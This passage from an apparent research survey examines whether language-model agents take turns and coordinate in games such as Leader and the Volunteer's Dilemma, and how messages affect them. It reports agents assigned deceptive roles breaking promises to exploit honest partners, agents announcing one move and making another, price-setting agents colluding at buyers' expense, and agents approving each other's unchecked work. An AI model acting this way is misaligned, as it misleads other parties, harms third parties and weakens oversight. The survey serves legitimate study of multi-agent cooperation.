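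GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did far better than the small models. Two copies that randomised in the same way could hardly get so close to the best result, so something must have distinguished them. Most likely, the experiment queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which would let both follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the smaller models' failures to the lack of a signal or player number that could break the tie. If the prompts did identify the players, those models had such a signal and failed to use it.

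GPT-5.6 Luna did worse in Battle of the Sexes, scoring only about 0.5 to 0.6. In this game the copies also have to agree on whose favourite to choose, which is the same conflict as in Leader. The test covers a single round, so it doesn't measure whether the copies would swap roles afterwards. The results do suggest that copies of the best models of mid-2026 could often make the different first moves that turn-taking needs, as long as something distinguishes them.

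The researchers also tested the smaller models in games between two teams of two or three agents each. When each agent had three options instead of two, most scores fell below 0. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did not take part because running them would have cost too much, so it is not known whether they would also succeed in games with more than two agents.

### Sharing a scarce resource

With more than two agents, turn-taking means rotating access to something that not everyone can use at once. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language-model agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource, such as energy or computing power. The system could serve one or two agents per round. If more agents requested the resource, the system overloaded and served none of them. Agents saw how many had requested it in recent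 rounds and how their own choices had turned out, but not who else had asked.

The study compared three smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) with three larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5). When four agents shared a system with room for two, the smaller models overloaded it in 53.8 percent of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5 percent. If each agent had decided by coin toss, the expected rate would have been 31.25 percent.

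But a coin toss is a demanding standard, because self-interested agents wouldn't follow it. An agent earned a point for requesting when there was room or for waiting when there was an overload, and it lost a point otherwise. An agent that waited while two others were served therefore lost a point. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium of a single round, each agent requests with probability 0.65 and the system is overloaded 57 percent of the time. The smaller models did about as well as selfish players who can't coordinate would in this equilibrium, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

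Mori and Johnson warn that the two groups may also have differed in the personalities assigned to the agents and in how much randomness the experimenters added. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload in a group of four requires at least three requests, so if 72.5 percent of rounds are overloaded, the average agent would take part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models belong to a category whose 42 members took part in overloads in an average of only 21 percent of rounds. Even if the other 23 members had never taken part in an overload, that average would be about 24 percent. Either the figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong, so the claim that more capable models coordinate worse needs stronger evidence.

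Personality made more difference than model size. Three agents sharing a single unit overloaded the system in 89 percent of rounds when all were told to be optimistic and in 25 percent when all were told to be cautious. The rate would be 50 percent in the mixed equilibrium. Agents told to do the opposite of what most others would do still overloaded it 70 percent of the time, because agents following the same instruction tend to make the same choice.

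A low overload rate did not guarantee every agent a share. About a quarter of all agents rarely requested a unit, and their longest wait for one averaged 73.5 rounds. Three agents went 100 rounds without being served. Three other agents requested a unit in every round and never got one because the system was always overloaded.

The agents had enough information to do better. With four agents and room for two, each could choose at random until exactly two made a request. After that, the two that had just been served would wait while the other two made requests. Each agent could work out its next move from its own last move and the number of requests, without knowing who the others were. Once the rotation began, each agent would average 0 points per round, compared with a loss of 0.44 in the mixed equilibrium, and no agent would wait more than one round for a turn.

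## Do messages help language-model agents cooperate?

Messages often help language-model agents cooperate when everyone does best by making the same move. They help less when the agents need to make different moves, as in Leader, and sometimes make things worse. Agents often announce one move and make another, though in some games this can benefit the whole group.

### Talking with people

Programs could use messages to cooperate with people before programs could hold a conversation. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) first compared 25 algorithms for repeated games. The best one, S++, switches between ready-made strategies according to their expected payoffs. When two copies played Snowdrift, each first tried to keep the better role, and both moved to fairer strategies when that failed. Against a program that never gave way, S++ learned to give in. With people,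 it reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, although people did not cooperate consistently with each other either.

Crandall and colleagues then attached prepared phrases to each strategy so that the program could signal its aims to its partner. The new version, S#, also favoured strategies that fitted its partner's latest proposal. In the final study, 66 volunteers played Snowdrift, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game, in which the fair solution is to take turns. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Without messages, S# often fails to cooperate with people, according to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*.

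S#'s phrases described the strategy it was following, so its partners had good reason to believe them, but a language model's messages have no built-in link to its next move.

Messages can still help when language-model agents play with people. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person, with a four in five chance of another round after each one. Participants playing against GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without chat and in 84 percent when they could chat once before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With or without chat, GPT-5.2 nearly always started by cooperating and rarely defected before its partner did, which left little room for more chat to improve cooperation.

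The payoffs were T=37, R=30, P=17 and S=0, so the best pattern was for both players to cooperate every round, and "let's both cooperate" is a complete plan. One conversation could also be enough in Leader, but the players would have to agree on a schedule for taking turns and on who goes first.

### Small models that changed moves together

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports the largest experiment with agents talking to each other. It used small versions of four open-weight models, Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5. Pairs of the same model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt or Harmony, a game in which yielding is always better for both players. The researchers described each game in six ways, for example as a contest between firms or a friendship, and ran 19,200 pairs. In half of the pairs,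 the agents exchanged one short sentence each before every move.

Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Independent coin tosses would give 50 percent, so the agents without messages were changing moves systematically. Among Qwen agents, 91.5 percent changed their move every round. They did this even in Harmony, where an agent never has a reason to stop yielding, so the switching was probably a habit and not a strategy.

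In Snowdrift, both agents changed moves in every round in 583 of 600 silent Qwen pairs and 526 of 599 silent Granite pairs. In 88 percent of those Qwen pairs and 80 percent of those Granite pairs, the two agents moved in step, both yielding in one round and both taking in the next. This could look like turn-taking to an observer who watched only one agent. But with Snowdrift payoffs of T=5, R=3, S=1 and P=0, agents that move in step average 1.5 points each per round, while agents that take turns average 3.

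These pairs never broke the symmetry between them. Two agents that switch moves every round will take turns only if their first moves differ. Otherwise, they match each other until one of them fails to switch. Tit-for-tat can't explain this pattern, because two tit-for-tat players who start with the same move keep repeating it.

Messages mostly replaced the cycling with mutual yielding. The table shows what happened in Snowdrift, averaged over the four models.

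| Outcome in Snowdrift | Without messages | With messages | Average payoff in Snowdrift | Average payoff in the chore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 48.3% | 75.3% | 3 | 1 |
| One takes, one yields | 26.6% | 18.3% | 3 | 4 |
| Both take | 25.2% | 6.4% | 0 | 0 |

The average payoff in Snowdrift rose from 2.25 to 2.81. Payoffs rose in the other three games too.

Lorè and colleagues compared agents with and without messages in 96 combinations of model, game and description. Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 combinations and clearly increased it in five, all of which described the agents as friends or colleagues.

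### Did the words matter?

The instructions forbade the agents to reveal their moves in their messages, so the two credibility tests for announcements don't apply. The messages could at most express an attitude, such as an interest in mutual benefit.

To test the messages' effect, Lorè and colleagues replayed the same decisions but varied the text before each one. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points, while unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, unrelated text lowered the rate slightly more than the real message did. The latest message made almost no difference for Gemma or Granite, although Granite's switching rate was 73.5 points lower when whole games were played with messages than without them.

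One possible explanation is that the models tend not to repeat the letter they have just written, and that writing a sentence in between interrupts this tendency. Lorè and colleagues consider such a tendency consistent with the cycling, but they did not test it. The words did have some influence, since all four models became less steady when the researchers presented the unrelated sentences as the partner's message in place of the partner's real words.

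### What the same push would do in Leader

None of the four games has Leader's payoff order, so what follows about Leader is an inference. In all four, mutual yielding gives the pair at least as much in total as any other outcome, so a push towards yielding could hardly do harm. In the chore, with T=5, S=3, R=1 and P=0, the same push would lead to a poor outcome. If the agents made the same moves there as in Snowdrift, messages would cut clashes from 25 to 6 percent of rounds but also lower the average payoff slightly, from 1.55 to 1.49 tasks. Both averages are below the 2.14 that agents get in the mixed equilibrium and far below the 4 they would get by taking turns.

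Based on the models' payoffs in Snowdrift, messages would help Qwen and Granite a little, because even mutual yielding is better than cycling in step, but would hurt Falcon and Gemma. With messages, all four would average between about 1.3 and 1.7 tasks.

These models did not respond much to payoffs. With messages, they yielded 82 to 90 percent of the time in all four games, although the games call for quite different behaviour. Agents might play differently once they saw Leader's payoffs, but this result is a reason to doubt it.

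It's also possible that messages pushed the agents towards the letter A rather than towards yielding. The researchers always labelled yielding A and taking B. If A had meant taking in Leader, the same push would have led both agents to take more often. With either labelling, the agents would make the same move more often, but they need to make different moves.

The measure of steadiness would also be misleading in Leader. A pair that takes turns perfectly would get the worst possible score because both agents change moves every round, while a pair in which one agent always takes would get the best. Lorè and colleagues themselves caution that an agent can change moves every round and still be perfectly predictable.

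### Recovering from mistakes

Messages can also help agents recover when a move goes wrong. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), pairs of agents running Google's Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. The experiment reversed one move in ten at random, so an agent couldn't be sure whether its partner had meant to defect. Each agent wrote its message after choosing its move, and its partner read it before the next round, so the messages worked mainly as explanations of the last move and promises about later ones.

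The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. Neutral agents tried to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents avoided deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents had instructions to mislead their partner for their own benefit.

After both players had taken, neutral agents returned to yielding with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. If these rates were constant, messages would cut an agent's average wait before yielding again from about 11 rounds to under 5. In one game without messages, two neutral agents each retaliated while the other tried to make peace, and by round 20 both were taking permanently. In a game with messages, both agents took in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and they went back to yielding in round 18.

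The message "I hope we can both cooperate" would not resolve a clash in Leader. If both agents responded by yielding, they would replace one poor outcome with another. They would need a message specifying who yields next.

### Cover for a deceiver

Deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their promises to yield, while neutral agents broke 1.1 percent and benevolent agents broke none. The deceptive agents were instructed to deceive, so this result shows how well a model can carry out a deceptive role but not how often it would deceive unprompted.

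Deception mostly failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where partners stopped yielding and both players got low payoffs. Tirapongprasert and colleagues then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful characters spread. Deceptive agents died out when agents could send messages. Without messages, a population of deceivers could resist the other characters in 26 percent of the simulations.

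The results were very different in a game with four players, who shared a supply of apples. In each round, an agent could harvest, which earned it a share of the apples, or clean, which kept pollution from destroying the supply but earned the agent nothing. The researchers placed one agent in a group with three others that all had a different character from it.

| Group | Lone agent's payoff, without → with messages | Each other agent's payoff | Group total |
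|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 → 7.13 | 2.14 → 1.38 | 10.18 → 11.27 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 → 7.87 | 2.03 → 1.21 | 10.01 → 11.50 |
| One benevolent, three neutral | 2.03 → 2.17 | 2.45 → 2.07 | 9.38 → 8.38 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 4.03 → 1.50 | 1.72 → 2.39 | 9.19 → 8.67 |

Messages nearly doubled a lone deceiver's payoff among benevolent agents. Deceivers had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested. The benevolent agents cleaned more than they did without messages, and they could not keep the deceiver away from the apples. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player can stop cooperating with a particular partner.

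In the groups without a deceiver, messages lowered the total payoff. Tirapongprasert and colleagues explain that the agents cleaned too much and left apples unharvested. This is the closest evidence for the concern about Leader. In both games, the group does best when some agents take while others yield, and here honest messages led to too much yielding.

A yielder in Leader is in a similar position to the cleaners. It can refuse to yield to a partner that breaks its promise to take turns, but it then loses 3 tasks that round. A deceiver might therefore do better in Leader than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although no experiment here tests this.

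The researchers also looked for signs of planned lies. They found none in the text of deceptive agents' private reasoning, but a classifier trained on the model's internal activity perfectly separated deliberately broken promises from those broken only by a random reversal. This is limited evidence of planned lies, because the classifier read the activity at the point where the agent stated its move and may have detected the choice of move rather than an intention to deceive. Also, only 25 of the 1,261 promises were in the accidental group.

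### When a broken announcement helps everyone

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games with three to five players. The models departed from their announced moves in 56.6 percent of cases. The researchers had written into each model's prompt what it had "publicly announced", what the other players had announced, and an instruction to maximise its own outcome. This let them test every possible combination of announcements, but because the models had not chosen their own, "broken promise" is a rather strong term. In most departures, the model's stated reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

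Whether a departure does harm depends on the game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, somebody has to do an unpleasant job. A volunteer gets 0, and everyone else gets 1 if at least one player volunteers and −5 if nobody does. Volunteering corresponds to yielding, so T=1, S=R=0 and P=−5. With two players this would be the best-shot game, which lies on the border between Snowdrift and Leader.

| The model's announcement | The others' announcements | Effect of departing on the model | Effect on the group |
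|---|---|---|---|
| Will volunteer | at least one other volunteer | 0 → 1 | the job still gets done |
| Won't volunteer | no volunteers | −5 → 0 | the job now gets done |
| Will volunteer | no other volunteers | 0 → −5 | the job doesn't get done |
| Won't volunteer | at least one volunteer | 1 → 0 | no difference |

Half of the test cases fall in the top two rows at every group size. A self-interested agent that believed the others' announcements would therefore depart from its own exactly half the time and never hurt anyone. GPT-5-mini did this at all three group sizes. Across the nine models, departures averaged about 37 percent in this game, and more than nine in ten of them helped the model without harming the group. Qwen3-235B kept every announcement in groups of three and four, even when it had announced that it would not volunteer and nobody else would either, which left everyone with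 −5.

The same reasoning applies to Leader. If both agents in the chore have announced "take", or both have announced "yield", one of them should switch. But if both switch, their moves match again. The one-round study could not detect this problem, because it tested one model at a time and calculated the result as if everyone else kept to their announcements.

### What happens when every agent departs

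In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent planned privately, announced a move in turn and then chose its actual move. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 60 percent of Claude agents and 98 percent of Llama agents announced that they would volunteer. No agent then volunteered in any of the 20 groups for each model, so everyone got −5, the worst possible outcome. Each agent that expected another to volunteer had a reason not to volunteer itself.

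Repeating the game helped only partly. Over all ten rounds, the average payoff was −0.38 for Llama, −0.73 for GPT-5.2 and −1.39 for Claude, all below the 0 that an agent can guarantee itself by always volunteering. Five agents that took turns would average 0.8.

The El Farol Bar game also rewards taking turns. An agent scores 10 for going to the bar if fewer than half of the agents go, −5 for going otherwise, and 0 for staying at home. Five agents could take turns going in pairs and average 4 each per round. Groups of Claude agents averaged 0.71 per round, GPT-5.2 groups averaged −0.88, and Llama groups averaged almost exactly 0. In nearly every round, the Llama agents announced that they would go and then all stayed at home.

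The results were different when one Claude agent joined four Llama agents. When the Claude agent announced first, it averaged 7.40 and the Llama agents about 0.04. It seems to have dominated, nearly always taking while the others nearly always yielded, although the bar had room for a second visitor. The paper's discussion calls the payoff gaps in this game minimal, below 0.40, but its full results contradict this.

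Gaps also appeared in the Diner's Dilemma, a group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which five people split a restaurant bill equally and ordering the expensive meal counts as taking. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged a payoff of 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. These payoffs imply that the Llama agent ordered the cheap meal about half the time and the Claude agents almost never did. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. This explanation fits all-Llama groups less well. They broke 98 percent of their announcements but still cooperated almost perfectly, because they nearly always announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one.

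### The same messages in another language

The effect of messages can depend on the language, even with the same game and model. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Agents played either one round or ten, and each had a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality.

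In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages made Llama agents more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English experiments, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. They made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages.

Buscemi and colleagues also used Battle of the Sexes, a game similar to Leader. In Vietnamese, Llama agents did at least as well with messages as without them, but in English and Arabic they often did slightly worse with messages, especially when they played only one round. Without messages, GPT-4o agents almost always failed to coordinate at first, but improved to a moderate level over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and finished at a lower level.

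This result is worse than in Farrell's model or in Cooper and colleagues' experiment with people, where two-way announcements helped a little. The agents may have used their messages to argue for their own favourites, but the researchers measured only the length of the messages, not what the agents proposed. Each combination of settings had only ten runs, and the results varied widely, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

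### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | Rounds | Messages | Best pattern | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crandall and colleagues | repeated | prepared phrases linked to the program's strategy | depends on the game | cooperation doubled |
| Anwar and Georgalos | 5 on average | free chat with a person | all yield | people yielded far more |
| Lorè and colleagues | 10 | one sentence that may not reveal the move | all yield, tied with taking turns in Snowdrift | more mutual yielding |
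| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma | 30 | written after the move | all yield | better recovery from mistakes |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, shared apples | 30 | written after the move | some take, some yield | deceivers gained, honest groups lost |
| Shi and colleagues, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | 1 | announcements assigned by the researchers | depends on the game | 56.6% departures |
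| Shi and colleagues, *When Agents Lie* | 10 | agents' own announcements | depends on the game | 0 to 98.6% departures |
| Buscemi and colleagues, Battle of the Sexes | 1 or 10 | agents' own messages | one takes, one yields | often worse coordination |

How well messages work seems to depend most on the order of the payoffs. They did best in games where everyone should make the same move, especially if nobody gains by breaking the agreement. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) found that simple messages raised cooperation in Stag Hunt from 0 to 96.7 percent. Messages did worst in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the bar game and Battle of the Sexes, where the agents have to settle who gets the better role. Experiments with people show the same contrast.

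Repeating a game changes the consequences of breaking an announcement, because the other agents can remember it. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round but only about a fifth of them after that. Their payoffs hardly changed, because they kept ordering the expensive meal and were just more honest about it. Announcements can therefore become more reliable without any increase in cooperation. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10 percent in the first round to 33 percent in the last.

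It also matters who writes the messages and when. A model that departs from an announcement in its prompt may only be correcting somebody else's bad plan, but an agent that privately plans to take, announces that it will yield and then takes has misled the others. In the ten-round study, most departures in the Diner's Dilemma were misleading in this way, compared with only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's departures in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the agents usually changed their minds after hearing the other announcements, which is reasonable if another agent has already offered to do the job.

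GPT-5.2 was a dependable partner for people in Anwar and Georgalos's Prisoner's Dilemma, but in groups of five copies playing the similar Diner's Dilemma, it went against 97 percent of its announcements. The two experiments differ in the number of players, the kind of partner and the form of the messages, so we can't tell which of these changed its behavior.

None of these studies tried letting only one agent announce its move, the arrangement that worked best for people in Battle of the Sexes.

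## Which conditions for reciprocity hold in real multi-agent AI systems?

Experimenters decide who plays whom, for how long and for what payoffs, but companies that deploy agents often don't specify any of this. An agent's session may end after ten minutes, or a new model may replace it overnight. When agents from two companies interact, neither company may know what the other's agent is working on. How much this matters depends on the payoffs.

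### Two companies and one traffic service

Suppose two delivery companies each run an agent that plans routes. The agents share a traffic service that allows them one large query per minute between them. Both agents receive the answer, but the one that asks chooses the district it covers. If A asks and B waits, A plans five routes that minute. B plans three, because some of its routes cross the same district. If both wait, each plans one route from old data. If both ask, the service rejects both queries and blocks both agents for the rest of the minute, so neither plans any routes.

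Asking corresponds to taking and waiting to yielding, so the payoffs are T=5, S=3, R=1 and P=0. These are the same payoffs as in the chore, and their order makes this a Leader game. Agents that take turns again average 4 a minute each, compared with about 2.14 in the mixed equilibrium.

The payoff order depends on both agents receiving the service's answer. If the service sent data only to the agent that asked, as many real rate-limited services probably do, a waiting agent would plan one route whatever the other did. S would then equal R, which puts the game on the border between Leader and Snowdrift. Taking turns would still be the best even split, but a waiting agent would no longer benefit when the other asked.

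### A partner that lasts

The companies may share the service for years even if no agent runs for more than a few minutes. If turns are recorded under each company's account, a new agent can look up which company asked last and continue the alternation. Without that record, the pair has to settle again who goes first. Agents that follow Lau and Mui's rule of randomising and then alternating each plan about 3.7 routes a minute if such restarts happen every ten minutes on average, and about 2.8 if they happen every two minutes.

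A new agent does not automatically pick up a joint habit. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied two language-model agents that had come to approve each other's unchecked work. Replacing one of them stopped the mutual approval, at least at first, although the remaining agent often continued its part.

An agent may not notice when its partner's model is replaced. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that pick a model from a portfolio each round without revealing the choice to the opponent. It also measured how ten models play Snowdrift. The medium-sized version of Granite 4.1 took in 96 percent of rounds, while the smaller and larger versions never did. An agent used to one version could therefore clash with its replacement. But the models saw only the current round, so the figures don't show how they would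 respond to a partner's record.

### Recognition and memory

A language model by itself retains nothing between calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. Whether an agent can reciprocate therefore depends partly on how developers build its harness.

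Two agents need only a record of who asked last to take turns. One line in the prompt can hold that record, but a harness that shortens a long history could delete it.

An agent needs to recognise its partners only if it has more than one, since it may then owe a turn to one company and not to another. An account number in the service's log identifies a partner better than the model's name, because both companies may use the same model.

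Cooperation can also depend on whether the record shows each agent's choices or only their total. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running Google's Gemini Pro repeatedly bid for network capacity or chose how much of a product to make. Groups that could see each agent's choices learned to cooperate, while groups that saw only the total behaved erratically, even though the total was all they needed to work out their payoffs. Agents sharing a service that reports only "limit exceeded" could have similar trouble cooperating.

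### A future that matters

An agent instructed to finish one job has no stake in what happens afterwards, but its designers can change this in the prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on DeepSeek-R1 compete on price, and told them to maximise profit over either a longer period (patient agents) or a shorter one (impatient agents). Two patient agents settled about 22 percent above the competitive price, which is the price self-interested sellers would choose in a single round. A patient and an impatient agent settled about 10 percent above it, and two impatient agents settled close to it. The sellers' cooperation came at the buyers' expense.

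In Yao and colleagues' ten-round games, cooperation declined as the last round approached. The traffic service gives agents no such temptation to stop cooperating near the end, so interacting only a few times mainly makes the early clashes matter more.

Yao and colleagues also gave their cooperative agents a lot of help in the prompt for the bidding game. They explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, suggested a low bid as a signal, and told the agents to match low bids and punish exploitation. The experiment shows that agents can carry out a reciprocal strategy, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would find one themselves.

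### Payoffs that both sides understand

When Yao and colleagues' agents did not know each other's payoffs, they assumed that these were like their own. This happens to be right in the traffic case, but it would be wrong if waiting cost one company much more than the other. After a clash, B could not then tell whether A had made a mistake, had an emergency or meant to keep the better role permanently.

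The agents kept matching each other's choices when the product's worth to them differed slightly, but switched abruptly to selfish play once the difference passed a certain size. Unequal information also weakened cooperation among the sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study. When one seller had less access to its rival's past prices, the price increase fell from 22 to 7 percent.

### Freedom to choose partners

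Players of the online card game could favour helpful group members, but two companies that share one service cannot choose another partner. If a rival service let B plan 3.5 routes a minute, B would stay as long as the two took turns but leave if A always asked, because B would then get only 3.

However, A might gain if B left, since it could then ask every minute and plan five routes. The threat to leave works only if A needs B for something else, such as half the subscription fee. If that half is worth more than one route a minute, A gains more by sharing the turns. The threat is stronger in the chore, because an agent whose partner leaves has to do every repair itself and drops from 5 tasks to 3.

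The ability to leave would matter most to weaker agents. In the bargaining games of *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), stronger models consistently gained at the expense of weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a payoff of 83.35 when it made the proposals to GPT-4.1 mini.

### If waiting becomes costly

Now suppose a company pays a penalty worth *c* routes whenever its agent waits. S and R fall by *c*, while T and P stay the same.

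| Cost of waiting | T, S, R, P | Game | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Leader | turns can last at any discount factor |
| 2 | 5, 1, −1, 0 | Hero | the same, but cautious agents now clash instead of both waiting |
| 4 | 5, −1, −3, 0 | Route Choice | turns need a discount factor of at least 0.2 |
| 7 | 5, −4, −6, 0 | Route Choice | turns need a discount factor of at least 0.8 |
| 9 | 5, −6, −8, 0 | T > P > S > R | taking turns is worse than always clashing |

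Once the cost *c* exceeds 3, an agent loses by waiting even when it knows that the other will ask. To wait, it needs a reason to expect its own turn later, and the threshold for patience is (*c* − 3)/5. A lasting partner, a reliable record and a future that matters are useful but not essential in ordinary Leader, and they become necessary when the cost is above 3.

### If a third agent joins

Suppose a third company joins and the limit stays at one query a minute. An agent that asks alone plans five routes, and the other two plan three each. If queries collide, the agents that sent them plan none, and an agent that waited plans one. If the three agents take turns asking, each averages 3.67 routes a minute. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent asks with probability 0.38, exactly one asks in 44 percent of minutes, and each averages 1.94 routes a minute.

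Rotation also takes longer to set up with three agents than with two. The first success settles the whole order for a pair, but in a group of three it leaves two agents in identical positions, and they have to break the symmetry again. Even when agents ask at the rates that settle the order fastest, three agents need 4.25 minutes on average, compared with two minutes for a pair.

An established pair also has a reason to keep the newcomer out. If A and B keep alternating, they average 4 each and the newcomer gets 3 every minute. Admitting it to the rotation would lower their average to 3.67. If the newcomer protested by asking out of turn, it would get nothing instead of 3, so dominance by a pair is as stable as dominance by one agent.

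### If one agent's tasks are worth more

So far, a route has been worth the same to both companies. Suppose instead that A delivers medicine and each of its routes is worth three of B's. A's payoffs all triple, to 15, 9, 3 and 0. This doesn't change A's preferences, so taking turns and either kind of dominance remain equilibria, but it does change how fair each one looks.

| Pattern | Value to A | Value to B | Total | Principle that favours it |
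|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always asks | 15 | 3 | 18 | utilitarian: highest total |
| They take turns | 12 | 4 | 16 | Nash: highest product of the two |
| B always asks | 9 | 5 | 14 | egalitarian: highest payoff for the worse-off side |

A's company can argue that a turn is worth 6 to A and only 2 to B, so alternating wastes value. B's company can reply that A gets more than B even when A is waiting. Someone else might propose dividing turns in proportion to their value, with A asking in three minutes out of four, for payoffs of 13.5 to A and 3.5 to B. All three positions are reasonable, and equilibrium theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

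Coordination can fail if each company builds its own answer into its agent. If A's agent aims for the highest total and B's for equality, both ask every minute and get nothing. If the aims are swapped, both wait and get 3 and 1. If A's agent claims every turn while B's alternates, they clash every other minute and average 7.5 and 1.5, far less than either would get from taking turns.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

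*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for agents trained by separate developers. It starts with a Battle of the Sexes in which one joint choice pays 4 and 1, the other pays 2 and 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. The first choice maximises the total payoff, the second gives equal payoffs, and a fair coin toss between them maximises the product of the players' expected payoffs. In the ordinary, symmetric game, every impartial principle leads to a fair coin toss, so the disagreement arises only when the stakes are unequal.

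Agents were trained with LOLA, which anticipates a partner's learning, and with a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen principle. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from separate training runs cooperated well because there was one obvious way to do it. In the unequal games, they did much worse when their principles differed.

Stastny and colleagues also built agents that accept more than one principle. Such an agent picks a new one at random when its partner seems to be following a different principle, and it punishes only real defection. The table gives scores from a game in which agents collect coins on a grid. A score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one principle, and 0 means complete failure to cooperate.

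| First player | Second player wants the highest total | Second player dislikes inequality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Dislikes inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The players' positions in this game are unequal, so cooperation depends on which player holds which view. One combination of views nearly eliminated cooperation, but swapping the views between the players barely reduced it. If the second player always dislikes inequality, making the first player flexible raises the score from 0.12 to 0.91.

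But a flexible agent ends up following the principle of a stubborn partner. In the medicine example, suppose each company's agent either insists on every turn or accepts whichever principle the other follows. B's company gets 5 if only its agent is stubborn, 3 if only A's is, and nothing if both are. If both are flexible and settle on either principle with equal probability, it gets about 4 on average. Both companies' payoffs therefore have the same order as in Snowdrift, and the conflict over turns becomes a conflict over which agent to deploy. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off between flexibility and vulnerability fundamental.

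Their agents also knew each other's rewards, but companies may have good reason to hide or exaggerate their rewards. For example, if urgent work earns extra turns, every company will describe its work as urgent.

Later studies suggest that giving a language model a principle is not enough to make the model follow it well. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents with different ethical frameworks negotiated how to divide resources, but they did not consistently do best on the measure that matched their own framework. An agent's partner also influenced the division, so testing one agent alone would not predict it.

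People and AI agents may also follow different norms without anyone noticing. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and statistical agents that calculate the best offer. People made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and the statistical agents rejected many and pushed for more. Overall results could look similar despite these differences. In Leader, an agent that accepts most offers would avoid clashes but often end up in the worse role.

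Agents can fail to coordinate when they follow different conventions, even if their interests don't conflict. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together the models blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

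Hammond and colleagues use *miscoordination* for a failure among agents with the same goal, and *conflict* for any wasteful outcome among agents whose goals partly differ. By that definition, a clash over the traffic service is conflict even if neither agent is hostile. Permanent dominance is not conflict, because any outcome better for one agent would be worse for the other. An evaluator who looked only for conflict would find the minutes wasted in clashes but miss the unfairness of permanent dominance.

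### Remedies by design

Designers can set the order themselves instead of waiting for agents to find one. The table compares several ways to do this in the medicine example.

| Remedy | Value to A | Value to B | Paid to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation, or a public coin toss each minute | 12 | 4 | 0 |
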